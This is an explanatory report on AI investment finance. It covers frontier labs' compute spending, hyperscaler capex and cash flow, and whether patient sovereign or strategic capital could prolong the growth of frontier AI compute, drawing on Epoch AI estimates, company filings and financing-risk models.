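# Sovereign and strategic investors and the financial limit on frontier AI compute growth

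## What frontier computing costs and who pays for it

A few companies, called frontier labs, build the most capable artificial intelligence models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Training a model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips, and the total is called the model's training compute. For leading language models, training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI. The computing that a dollar buys has risen by only about 30% a year, so labs have had to spend far more each year to keep up that growth.

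Most investors in frontier computing want their money back with a profit, and at some level of spending they may decline to supply more. The financial limit is the point at which compute spending stops growing because investors will not supply more money on terms the builders can meet. Spending could reach this limit while engineers still have plenty to build.

Sovereign wealth funds and strategic investors could raise the financial limit on frontier compute growth, because both may accept later or lower returns than an ordinary shareholder would. Sovereign wealth funds, such as Saudi Arabia's PIF, Abu Dhabi's Mubadala and Singapore's GIC, are state-owned investment funds. Strategic investors, such as Amazon, Google and the chip designer Nvidia, are companies that invest partly to gain sales, supply or technology.

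### How money becomes a training run

A lab with no data centres of its own raises cash from investors and customers and uses it to rent chips from a cloud company, which has already paid for the chips, the building and the power connection. OpenAI and Anthropic get nearly all their compute this way. Google DeepMind and Meta's lab use chips that their parent companies own. xAI built its own data centres in Memphis, then agreed in 2026 to rent one of them, and part of another, to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year.

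Most of the world's AI chips belong to the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies. The term covers Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and usually Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that these five companies together held 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Their spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips is called capital expenditure, or capex.

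Anthropic's prospectus for its share sale in late 2026 shows that the company's three main cloud suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, have also invested in it, buy its models and compete with it (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Anthropic has also signed deals with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029. Under a newer scheme, Anthropic Direct, partners find the land and power and run the buildings, and Anthropic leases the capacity for $125.2 billion over five years.

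Anthropic amended its first filing a week later. The new total was about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, including $121.3 billion for Google's cloud, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Some of these contracts run for as long as twenty years, so the total doesn't show what Anthropic will owe in any one year, but it is about thirteen times the company's annualized third-quarter revenue ($17 billion for the quarter).

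According to the same filing, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on compute under short-term commitments, which it said costs "significantly more" than compute under multi-year contracts. A lab that can commit to paying for years ahead gets its chips more cheaply, so long-term investment may reduce a lab's compute budget a little as well as help fill a gap in it.

Labs use their chips for research and development and for inference, which means running finished models for users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and about $2 billion on inference; in 2025 the split was closer to even. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion training models in 2025, and Epoch AI infers from press reports that it spent another $2.7 billion on inference.

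The training runs that produce released models account for a small share of developers' research and development compute spending. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimated that share at about 10% for OpenAI in 2024. The rest went to experiments, generating training data and models that OpenAI never released. The estimates for two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, were about 23% and 12%. The sample is only three companies and the error bars are wide, but the share is low in all three.

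A financial limit would apply to a lab's total spending, and training compute is only part of that. A lab whose budget stopped growing could still enlarge its biggest training run for a while by taking chips away from experiments or users. It would also keep getting more computing per dollar as chips improved. A halt in spending growth would therefore slow the growth of training compute, probably by a lot, but would not stop it immediately.

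### The size of the bill

Four of the hyperscalers publish forecasts (guidance) for their yearly capex. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a running tally of cloud companies' investment, adds up the figures as of October 2026. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports Microsoft's spending for the quarter.

| Company | 2026 guidance in January | 2026 guidance in October | Spent, July–September 2026 |
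|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200bn | $220bn | $78.7bn |
| Alphabet | $175–185bn | $195–205bn | $51.4bn |
| Meta | $115–135bn | $135–145bn | $34.9bn |
| Microsoft | $140bn or more (estimate) | $170bn | $45.2bn |
| Together | $640bn or more | $720–740bn | over $210bn |

The third-quarter total was 84% higher than a year earlier and brought spending for the first nine months to more than $515 billion. Alphabet expects its capex to "increase significantly" in 2027, and Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more". Fitzgerald thinks combined spending is likely to reach a trillion dollars that year.

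In May, Epoch AI described hyperscaler capex as growing at a fairly steady 70% a year. Because chips are also getting cheaper, each year's spending at that growth rate buys two to three times as much new computing capacity as the previous year's. Epoch AI also expected total global AI capex to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026, almost 1% of world GDP.

The labs' own bills are small compared with these numbers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times what it spent in 2025. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense at $18.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026, up from $4.4 billion in the same months of 2025. But these bills are rent, and a cloud company pays for chips and buildings up front, then recovers the cost from tenants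 over several years. To supply compute that rents for $50 billion a year, others have already spent considerably more than that.

### How much of it serves frontier labs

Only part of the $720–740 billion is spent on frontier AI. Amazon's total includes warehouses and other equipment for its retail business; its cloud arm accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion in the third quarter. In December 2025, IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026* (2025) estimated that about three quarters of the five hyperscalers' capex went directly to AI infrastructure. Much of that infrastructure is used for purposes other than frontier models, such as ranking posts and advertisements or renting chips to smaller developers.

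The best available figures for the labs' portion come from Epoch AI and measure computing power in use, not dollars. The unit is the H100-equivalent, which is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for the end of 2025.

| Lab | Compute in use, median (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Where the chips come from |
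|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | rents |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | rents |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | parent company, some rented |
| xAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | mostly owns |

The median estimates for the five labs add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chipmakers had sold some 20 million by then, but new chips take months to install. If the delay is one quarter, about 16 million were running and the five labs used 38% of them; if it is two quarters, about 12 million were running and the labs used just over half. Epoch AI concludes that the five labs together probably had less than half of the world's operational AI compute, with OpenAI alone at 10% to 15%.

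Combining "under half" with the three-quarters estimate suggests that perhaps about a third of hyperscaler capex was serving frontier labs at the end of 2025. This figure is rough because it mixes a share of spending with a share of installed chips. The portion has probably risen since, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the industry as a whole. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025.

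A lab's compute can grow faster than the industry's total only while the lab can still increase its share. In a simple case worked out by Epoch AI, two labs that together start with 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total each year would hold 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Until the labs have little share left to gain, frontier compute can keep growing faster than total spending would suggest. After that it cannot, and who finances the whole build-out becomes much the same question as who finances the labs.

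### Who puts up the money, and what they want for it

Hyperscalers have paid for most of their data centres with the cash their existing businesses generate. That cash belongs to shareholders, who let managers spend it in the hope of larger profits later. Free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus cash capex, was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, so more of the money now has to come from outside. Even Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported in June.

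Public shareholders want the share price to rise, and they can sell on any trading day. Investors in private funding rounds buy into a company before it lists. They want a large gain when it goes public or is sold, and they usually cannot sell their shares before then. Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. OpenAI has relied much more heavily on its investors. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites leaked 2025 accounts that show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Close to half of those costs were payments to Microsoft, a major OpenAI shareholder.

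Lenders want interest on schedule and their principal back. They gain nothing extra if AI turns out to be worth trillions, so they care mostly about the chance of failure and what they could sell the chips for afterwards.

Suppliers help finance AI developers because they want orders. Anthropic's prospectus lists $42 billion of potential financing from Broadcom, which helps design and supply AI chips, compared with $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Some suppliers also hold shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting stock whose holders are "primarily strategic business partners". Suppliers can also help without providing cash up front, through vendor-supported financing, in which they promise to cover part of the lenders' losses. This makes borrowing cheaper.

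States invest mainly through sovereign wealth funds. They want a financial return, and may also want data centres at home, access to advanced chips or influence with the countries that make those chips. It is hard to estimate how much return they would give up for these other aims.

### Waiting longer is different from accepting less

The cost of capital is the yearly return that lenders and shareholders require before they supply money. At 10% a year, an investor who puts in $100 needs $110 back after one year, $259 after ten or $673 after twenty. A builder can keep raising money only while investors believe that its projects will earn at least the return they require.

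Patient capital is money whose owner can wait many years for a return but still wants one. Return-insensitive capital is money whose owner accepts a lower expected return to serve another aim. People often confuse the two when they discuss sovereign funds. Suppose $100 invested in AI infrastructure pays nothing for twenty years and then pays $700, a return of slightly over 10% a year. A fund that requires 10% but must repay its own investors after ten years has to decline, while a patient owner with the same requirement can accept. If the final payment is only $300, the return is less than 6% a year and the patient owner declines too. Only an investor with another reason to want the data centre will fund it.

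If sovereign investors are patient but still want an ordinary return, AI has to earn that return eventually, and a fund that stops expecting it will stop investing, just as a pension fund would. If they will invest regardless of return, spending could continue even when no one expects a market return, up to what the funds can afford and their governments will tolerate.

Long-term investors are better suited to owning buildings, or shares in a lab, than chips. About 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years. The rest went on data centres, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years. An owner who waits 20 years for a payoff will have to replace the servers about three times.

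### What the extra money could change

If ordinary investors set an annual ceiling on the compute spending they would fund, a fixed yearly addition from sovereign or strategic investors would allow more compute every year from then on. Growth would still end soon afterwards. At 70% annual growth, even doubling the ceiling would extend growth by only about sixteen months. To extend it by several years, the extra money would have to grow almost as fast as compute spending. To remove the financial limit altogether, it would have to be so plentiful that a shortage of chips, electricity or useful things to compute stopped growth first. State money might also simply replace money that others would have supplied anyway, changing only who owns the shares.

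Some argue that shareholders and lenders will insist on a slowdown if spending runs ahead of profits for long. Others reply that states and suppliers can wait longer for returns, so they can keep funding the build-out after ordinary investors would have stopped. A third view is that finance does not currently limit growth, because the builders can already raise more money than they can turn into working chips and powered data centres.

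## The case that investors' demand for returns will slow compute growth

Investors who want a return will pay for another data centre only if they expect its revenue to cover the running costs, repay the cost of building it and provide the yearly return they require. If they require 10% a year and servers last six years, each $100 spent on servers has to bring in about $23 a year after running costs. Each $100 spent on a building that lasts 25 years has to bring in only about $11. For Alphabet's mix of roughly two thirds servers and one third buildings, the average is about $19.

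The case for building more data centres depends on the return on the next $100 invested, so an industry can earn a lot from the data centres it already has and still have no reason to build more. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), a study of past investment cycles, says that investment turns down when the return on the next investment no longer exceeds the cost of financing it. In past cycles, companies often kept raising investment even as central banks tightened credit, then overshot and cut back. S&P Global measures the intensity of a boom by comparing capex with depreciation, the yearly loss of value on assets that companies already own. By that measure, the AI build-out is already more intense than the dot-com boom was at its peak.

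Investors can't know what a data centre will earn until it is running. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* therefore predicts that they will fund one round, wait to see what the resulting products earn, and then decide whether to fund the next. Larger projects take longer to finish, so the time between decisions grows, which could slow compute growth even without a panic or a crash.

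### A lab that cares only about profit

*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) works out how much a profit-maximising firm should spend on training a large language model (LLM). The firm chooses the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) in the model, n; the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data, d; and the number of tokens it sells to customers, t.

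profit = price × t − (6nd + 2nt) / E

E is the number of arithmetic operations a dollar buys. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of data, and serving customers takes about two per parameter for each token sold. The last term is therefore the firm's computing bill in dollars.

Quality, q, rises slowly with size and data:

q = the smaller of a·n^α and b·d^β

Here a and b stand for the efficiency of the training methods, and α and β are both about 0.3. Quality improves only if the model and the amount of data both grow, so a sensible firm increases both. Doubling both quadruples the training cost and raises quality by only about 23%.

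The price per token is ω·f(q) − δ·t, where ω and δ are constants that set the size of the market. The price rises with the model's quality, q, and falls as the firm sells more tokens, t. To find f, Hao and Merrill suppose that each customer has a minimum quality below which the model is useless to them. The gain from a better model depends on how many customers have a minimum just above the present level. A single number, γ (gamma), describes how these minimums are distributed. At γ = −1, each further unit of quality adds as many new customers as the one before. At γ = 0, quality has to double each time to add the same number again. Above zero, demand levels off towards a maximum.

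Cheaper chips can raise the most profitable training budget. Each improvement in quality costs less, so the firm may buy so much more compute that its total bill goes up. Hao and Merrill prove upper limits on this effect. The most profitable budget grows at most in proportion to E when γ = 0, and at most as E to the power 1.86 when γ = −1. In the second case, doubling the operations per dollar makes the most profitable budget at most 3.6 times as large.

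They then compared these limits with growth rates from Epoch AI's dashboard, which showed training compute growing fivefold a year, operations per dollar growing 1.37-fold, and the efficiency of training methods growing threefold. With those inputs, the profitable training budget can grow at most 7.59-fold a year if γ = −1 and 4.11-fold if γ = 0, which Hao and Merrill take as a reasonable default. Fivefold growth exceeds the second limit and is consistent with their theory only if γ is about −0.77 or lower, meaning that demand barely diminishes as quality rises. They conclude that training expenditure is growing faster than is profitable under most values of γ.

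### Testing the model

Hao and Merrill's comparison mixes units, because their limits apply to training costs in dollars while the fivefold figure is growth in arithmetic operations. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a November update of the dashboard they used, estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, which is below the limit of 4.11 at γ = 0. Using 3.5 instead of 5 in the formula that gave −0.77 gives about −0.60, or about −0.54 if we also use Epoch AI's newer estimate that chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. Demand can therefore diminish much more than Hao and Merrill concluded before present growth becomes unprofitable.

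If chips stopped improving, however, computation would not get cheaper, and fivefold growth in compute would require fivefold growth in spending. Hao and Merrill's limit in that case is 4.66-fold even at γ = −1, which is below fivefold, so their conclusion would still hold.

The limits are also loose, as Hao and Merrill suspect, and the same profit function gives a tighter one. If a firm whose model is already good, with γ = −1, makes the model 1% larger and trains it on 1% more data, its training bill rises 2%. Quality rises 0.3%, and so does the amount customers are willing to pay. Revenue rises 0.6%, because a better model sells more copies and at a higher price. The extra cost equals the extra revenue when the training bill is 30% of revenue, and spending beyond that point reduces profit. The break-even share is about 23% at γ = −0.77, and at γ = 0 it shrinks towards zero as quality improves.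 The cost of serving customers lowers all these shares.

OpenAI spends well over 30% of its revenue on developing models. It planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If half of that went to research and development, as in 2025, developing models would cost about $25 billion. The quarterly figures in Dina (2026), *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, suggest revenue of roughly $35 billion for the year. Revenue would have to reach about $83 billion for development costs to fall to 30% of it. OpenAI trains models to earn later revenue, so the spending could still pay off, but only if sales more than double.

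Hao and Merrill hold market size fixed and vary only model quality. A lab whose market is growing can raise its training budget along with its revenue, but the budget can't outgrow revenue for long. That limit is easier to defend than the γ of −0.77 as a reason to expect investors' demand for returns to slow compute growth.

They also assume that the firm has no competitors. A lab with rivals loses customers when its model falls behind, so it has more reason than a monopolist to spend on quality. But rivals also push prices down, so the same spending earns the industry less. OpenAI has felt both effects. Dina lists aggressive price cuts among the reasons OpenAI's revenue picked up in the third quarter. Growth then stalled, partly because customers received GPT-6.2 poorly, according to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*.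 Competition probably keeps each lab spending for longer than would suit investors as a group, which would delay a slowdown and leave them with lower returns when it came.

The main result's assumption that training data are free and unlimited matters even more. If the firm runs out of data, a bigger model brings no benefit and cheaper chips only cut the training bill, by about 27% a year at the rate Hao and Merrill use. Any growth in spending would then be unprofitable. Real labs have other uses for the compute that the theory doesn't cover, such as generating data and running reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes.

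Hao and Merrill also rule out values of γ below −1, where each improvement would be worth more than the last. Some people in the industry believe AI works this way. Hao and Merrill discuss an essay in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argues that the value of intelligence rises super-exponentially and sees no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop soon. If Altman is right, the 30% limit does not hold. The theory also does not account for better models speeding up research on chips and training methods.

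### When the hyperscalers' own cash runs out

As long as hyperscalers can fund data centres with their own cash, they do not need to convince outside investors that the next one will be profitable. In *Hyperscaler capex is on trend to outpace their cash inflows* (2026), Isabel Juniewicz of Epoch AI estimated when that cash would no longer cover their capital spending.

Juniewicz took quarterly figures for all five hyperscalers from their filings with the US securities regulator and compared operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before any investment, with cash capex. The comparison leaves out new finance leases, which commit a company to future payments but require little cash at signing. Juniewicz then fitted a constant growth rate to each series from the second quarter of 2023, just after the release of GPT-4, to the first quarter of 2026. Operating cash flow grew about 23%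 a year and capex about 70%. At those rates, the five companies' combined capex would exceed their combined operating cash flow from around the third quarter of 2026.

| Company | When capex overtakes operating cash flow, on trend |
|---|---|
| Oracle | already had by June 2026 |
| Amazon | around mid-2026 |
| Alphabet | first quarter of 2027 |
| Meta | third quarter of 2027 |
| Microsoft | third quarter of 2028 |

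Alphabet and Meta already had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. This may not last, because cash flow is seasonal. Amazon, for example, collects much of its cash at the end of the year. Adjusting for seasonality delays the estimated date when the companies' combined free cash flow turns negative by about a quarter. Starting the cash-flow trend at a different date can put the estimate anywhere from the second to the fourth quarter of 2026.

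A larger uncertainty is that Juniewicz extended both trends without modelling what the new data centres will earn. If they earn enough, operating cash flow will grow faster and the gap will narrow. There are some signs of this in cloud computing, where Google's business grew 103% in the third quarter and Amazon's grew 39%, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate*. Some of that growth, though, comes from Anthropic paying the two companies for computing with money they invested in it.

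If the trends continue, capex would grow about 38% a year relative to operating cash flow. One year after capex overtakes operating cash flow, the companies would need to fund about 28% of it from other sources, and after two years nearly half. They could draw on savings for a while, but then they would have to borrow or sell new shares.

If companies came to rely on borrowing and new shares to fund data centres, outside investors would have a say they have not had until now. A company can spend its own cash without anyone's permission. Shareholders who dislike the plan can sell, but a lower share price does not reduce the cash the company holds. A company that borrows has to find willing lenders each time, and they can ask for a higher interest rate, demand collateral or refuse. A company that issues shares has to find buyers at a price existing shareholders will tolerate. As the sums grow,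 these investors carry more of the risk and will probably want a higher return, so the next data centre would have to earn more to be worth building.

Reported profits can hide this change. All five companies were still profitable when Juniewicz wrote, and their profits were growing. Buying $6 billion of servers that last six years uses $6 billion of cash at once but reduces profit by only $1 billion a year. According to S&P Global, the key risk of the build-out is the move from cash to debt before returns have justified the spending, although it finds that AI financing has not yet become as fragile as financing was in the dot-com years.

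### When one training system costs hundreds of billions

Vladimir Nesov, a writer on the forum LessWrong, starts from the cost of a single system for training a frontier model, including its buildings and power. *Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) put this cost at $4–5 billion in 2024, for about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and $22–28 billion for 2026, for a site in Abilene, Texas, with 400,000 to 500,000 newer chips. The cost was growing 2.35-fold a year. The computing power of the largest system was growing faster, about 3.55-fold a year, because chips were also improving.

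At that pace a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov called "borderline plausible", and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov thought investors would not pay for the 2030 system unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then. Once funding stopped growing, computing power would grow only as fast as chips got cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year. The computing power of a frontier system would have grown 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, and repeating that growth at that rate would take 22 years.

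Nesov's figure for 2026 has held up. The Abilene system was to have the capacity of 1 to 1.25 million H100s, and Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2, has the capacity of 1.5 million.

Under the investment rule of $19 a year for every $100 invested, the 2028 system would have to bring in roughly $26 billion a year after running costs, and the 2030 system roughly $145 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic together now have annualised revenue of about $131 billion, before any costs. They could plausibly support the 2028 system, but would need several times their present revenue to support the 2030 one.

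Readers of Nesov's post objected that investors would get more compute per dollar in a slowdown. One argued that Nvidia would have to accept lower profit margins, which could make data centres 30–60% cheaper. Nesov replied that even a 60% saving would shorten the 22 years by less than three. Another reader expected chip production to keep growing, so that available compute would rise about 1.56-fold a year instead of 1.4-fold. That is still far below 3.55-fold, so if these objections are right, the slowdown would be milder but would still happen.

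Nesov also doubted that AI would improve enough to earn the money. In 2025 there was little public evidence that reinforcement learning could add abilities beyond those a model had already learned from text. Text was also running short. A model trained on the 2028 system might need 1,400 trillion tokens, while the largest disclosed datasets held about 40 trillion. Progress since then has been better than that doubt implied. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which tracks the best models' performance, the frontier has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in late 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

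The *International AI Safety Report*, a review written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 governments and international bodies, raises a similar worry. The 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the computing cost of a frontier training run at about $500 million and projects a cost of $1–10 billion for the next generation. It describes the return on such investments as uncertain because of low consumer trust and companies' difficulties in adopting AI. If revenue does not follow, companies "may sharply reduce scaling investments". The fivefold yearly growth in training compute would then slow substantially, and progress would depend more on better algorithms. The report also describes a scenario for 2030, developed with the OECD, in which lower returns for investors help to slow AI progress, but it attaches no probability to that scenario. According to the report,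 chip manufacturing and energy could support present growth until about 2030, so investors' unwillingness to pay would be one of the things that could end it sooner.

Stock analysts expect hyperscalers' spending to level off. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows combined capex rising from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year until 2030. A $770 billion training system would take up about two thirds of a year's capex at that level. But analysts' recent forecasts have been too low. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*, the 70% growth trend pointed to $770 billion in 2026, and analysts were then forecasting less. Spending for 2026 is now on course to match the trend, so the analysts' forecast of a plateau is weak evidence about when growth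 will end.

### Revenue has outrun the warnings

Each of these arguments depends on AI revenue, and lab revenue has grown much faster than any of them allowed for. The table combines figures from Forlini, Dina and Ehsan. The figure for growth in compute spending comes from Epoch AI's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year, outpacing OpenAI’s 3x*.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
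| Revenue, April–June 2026 | $6.7bn | $11.6bn |
| Revenue, July–September 2026 | $10bn | $17.0bn |
| Compared with a year earlier | almost 3 times | 12 times |
| Latest annualised revenue | about $50bn (end of November) | about $81bn (end of October) |
| Operating result, July–September | −$10.9bn (adjusted) | −$0.6bn (+$2.5bn adjusted) |
| Yearly growth in compute spending | 3 times | 4 times |

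The two labs' combined revenue was about $27 billion in the third quarter, more than five times the figure a year earlier, while training costs have been growing 3.5-fold a year. Under the rule that training budgets can grow as fast as revenue, the two labs combined have had good reason to keep spending. The Safety Report warned about investments that fail to produce revenue, but the labs' investments have produced a great deal of revenue so far.

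Most of the support for this case comes from Anthropic, whose revenue has grown far faster than its compute spending. In the third quarter it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and came close to covering all its costs. OpenAI's revenue has only about kept pace with its compute spending. By its adjusted figures, it lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 in the second quarter, but its total loss still grew.

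The two companies' figures are not fully comparable. Anthropic counts sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. Annualised revenue is also less reliable than revenue already earned. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds twelve times its monthly subscription fees, so one busy month can raise the figure. Its actual third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $68 billion a year, below the annualised figure of $81 billion.

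Revenue growth is slowing at both labs. Anthropic's revenue rose 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Growth of 47% a quarter still compounds to about 4.6-fold a year, a little faster than its compute spending has been growing. At 30% a quarter, revenue would grow less than threefold a year, and the company would have to slow its spending growth or raise more from investors. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that growth in its annualised revenue would slow, possibly sharply.

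The labs' revenue is also small compared with the hyperscalers' spending. If three quarters of the hyperscalers' $777 billion of capex in 2026 goes to AI, that year's investment has to bring in about $110 billion a year after running costs, and 2027's investment will add to that. The labs don't have to supply all of this revenue, since much of the capacity serves other users. Even so, total AI revenue has to keep growing quickly just to pay for data centres that companies have already built or started.

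OpenAI shows how investors may react when growth stops. Its annualised revenue was about the same at the end of November as two months earlier, and roughly 20% below its plan. Forlini reports that the company is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering the valuation and the amount it sought, and that slower growth may be one reason. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026. It reportedly has $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough to sustain that rate for nearly three years without new funding.

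## The case that patient state money loosens the limit

A private investor who doubts that the next data centre will be profitable can decline to fund it. A sovereign wealth fund might still fund it, because its only client is a government, which may be willing to wait decades for a profit or may want something besides profit.

Mohammed Soliman, of the Middle East Institute in Washington, makes a moderate version of this case. Hancock (2026), in *The Gulf states are betting big on AI*, quotes him as saying that the Gulf's appetite for scale and speed gives Washington "an external accelerator" as spending on AI climbs. An accelerator would speed up the build-out but would not necessarily keep it going without private investors.

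In *Disappearing Gulf Capital* (2026), Rebecca Patterson, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, considers what would happen if Gulf investment stopped. The Iran war was then disrupting the Gulf's energy exports and raising its spending at home. Seven large Gulf funds had invested $119 billion in 2025, across all industries and mostly in the United States. If they pull back, Patterson sees "no obvious, equally large capital source waiting in the wings". The state investors of Japan, Norway and Singapore have different strategies or less money. Hyperscalers might have to borrow more, which could worry their shareholders.

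If Patterson is right, Gulf money already raises the financial limit somewhat, because other investors would not replace all of it on the same terms. But the limit would then depend partly on oil revenue and peace in the Gulf. Patterson expects Gulf investment to shrink but continue.

Neither Soliman nor Patterson says that state money would remove the limit. Aroko, a small advisory firm, comes closer in its newsletter, arguing that money with no minimum return "can sustain an overbuild" for much longer than private investors would tolerate. But Aroko still allows for an eventual correction, so it is claiming only a delay. It also describes the state investors in AI labs as "chasing returns, not governance", which is hard to reconcile with their having no minimum return.

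### What a lower required return is worth

The return an investor requires matters most when the payoff is far away. If equipment costs C, lasts n years and has to earn a yearly return of r, the cash it must bring in each year, after running costs, is

yearly cash = C × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

The table applies this to $100 billion of chips and $100 billion of buildings. For comparison, it also shows $100 billion of shares in a lab that pays nothing for ten years and then pays everything at once.

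| What $100bn buys | When it pays | Needed at 12% | Needed at 3% | Needed at 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that last 5 years | every year | $27.7bn | $21.8bn | $20.0bn |
| Buildings that last 25 years | every year | $12.7bn | $5.7bn | $4.0bn |
| Shares in a lab | once, after 10 years | $311bn | $134bn | $100bn |

An investor who accepts a 3% return instead of 12% needs 21% less cash from the chips each year. The saving is small because most of the $27.7 billion a year needed at 12% goes towards replacing the chips, which wear out or become outdated just as fast whoever owns them. Even an investor who wanted no profit would need $20 billion a year to recover the investment.

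If the amount customers will pay for computing is fixed, owners who require a 3% return could buy 27% more chips than owners who require 12%. Hyperscaler capex has been growing about 70% a year, so that is about five months of growth. Owners who require a 0% return could buy 39% more, or about seven months of growth. States would have to finance all the chips to have this much effect.

Lab shares are much more sensitive. A payoff ten years away is worth 2.3 times as much today to an investor who requires 3% as to one who requires 12%. In May 2026, when Anthropic (2026) raised money at a valuation of $965 billion, its annualised revenue was $47 billion, so most of that price rested on profits still years away. An investor who wanted 12% a year had to believe that the company would be worth about $3 trillion in 2036. At 3%, $1.3 trillion would do. (Both figures ignore dilution, the loss that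 existing shareholders bear when a company issues more shares.)

An investor that accepts low returns can therefore buy into a lab at a far higher price or much earlier, and the lab can spend the cash on compute. Sovereign money will probably loosen the limit more this way than by buying chips directly.

But patience alone doesn't lower the required return from 12% to 3%. Part of the 12% compensates investors for locking up their money, and part for the risk of losing it. A patient fund doesn't need the first part, but it still wants to be compensated for risk. If waiting accounts for three of the twelve percentage points, the fund requires 9%. Compared with a fund that requires 12%, its chips have to earn only 7% less, or $25.7 billion a year, and a payoff in ten years is worth 31% more to it. To accept 3%, the fund would need another reason to invest.

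Patient investors also earn less for waiting once a company goes public, as Anthropic and SpaceX did in 2026, because ordinary investors can then invest without locking up their money.

### Getting through a bad year for fundraising

A lab with good prospects can still fail if it needs money in a year when investors aren't supplying any. *Financing Risk and Innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2017) defines this financing risk as the risk that future investors will refuse to fund a firm's next stage even though the project's value, if fully funded, has not changed.

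In their model, a young firm has to raise the same sum in every round. After each round it may fail, find a buyer or need another round. A buyer pays less when the firm has nowhere else to raise money, because the firm can't afford to turn down a poor offer. So if investors expect money to be scarce next year, the firm is worth less today, and they may refuse to fund it for that reason alone. Money then becomes scarce as they expected, even though every investor is behaving rationally and the model contains enough money for every worthwhile project. The best firms get funded anyway and the worst never do, but funding for those in between depends on what investors expect other investors to do.

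Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's charts use a project that costs 100 per round. Each round has a 50% chance of finding a buyer, a 20% chance of failing and a 30% chance of leading to another round. The buyer pays 300 if money is easy to raise and 100 if it is scarce. The funding market has an 80% chance of staying the same from one round to the next, and investors require a 10% return. If the amounts are in millions of dollars, their formulas give the values below, which are the project's expected payoff in today's money minus its cost.

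| How investors fund the project | Money is easy to raise | Money is scarce |
|---|---|---|
| One round at a time | +$23m | −$35m |
| Two rounds promised, the second cancelled if the project fails | +$40m | +$30m |
| Two rounds paid whatever happens | +$21m | +$12m |

When money is scarce, investors won't fund this project one round at a time. A promise of two rounds makes it worth funding, because a buyer who arrives after the first round can't take advantage of a firm that has already secured its next one.

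More money alone does not achieve this. An investor who can afford two rounds but remains free to refuse the second will reassess the project after the first and make the same choice as everyone else. Knowing that, the investor won't fund the first round either. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf find only two solutions: a binding commitment, or enough capital to fund the project indefinitely from the returns on that capital. In their example, at a 10% discount rate, a firm that needs $5 million a year requires a backer with $50 million to dedicate to it.

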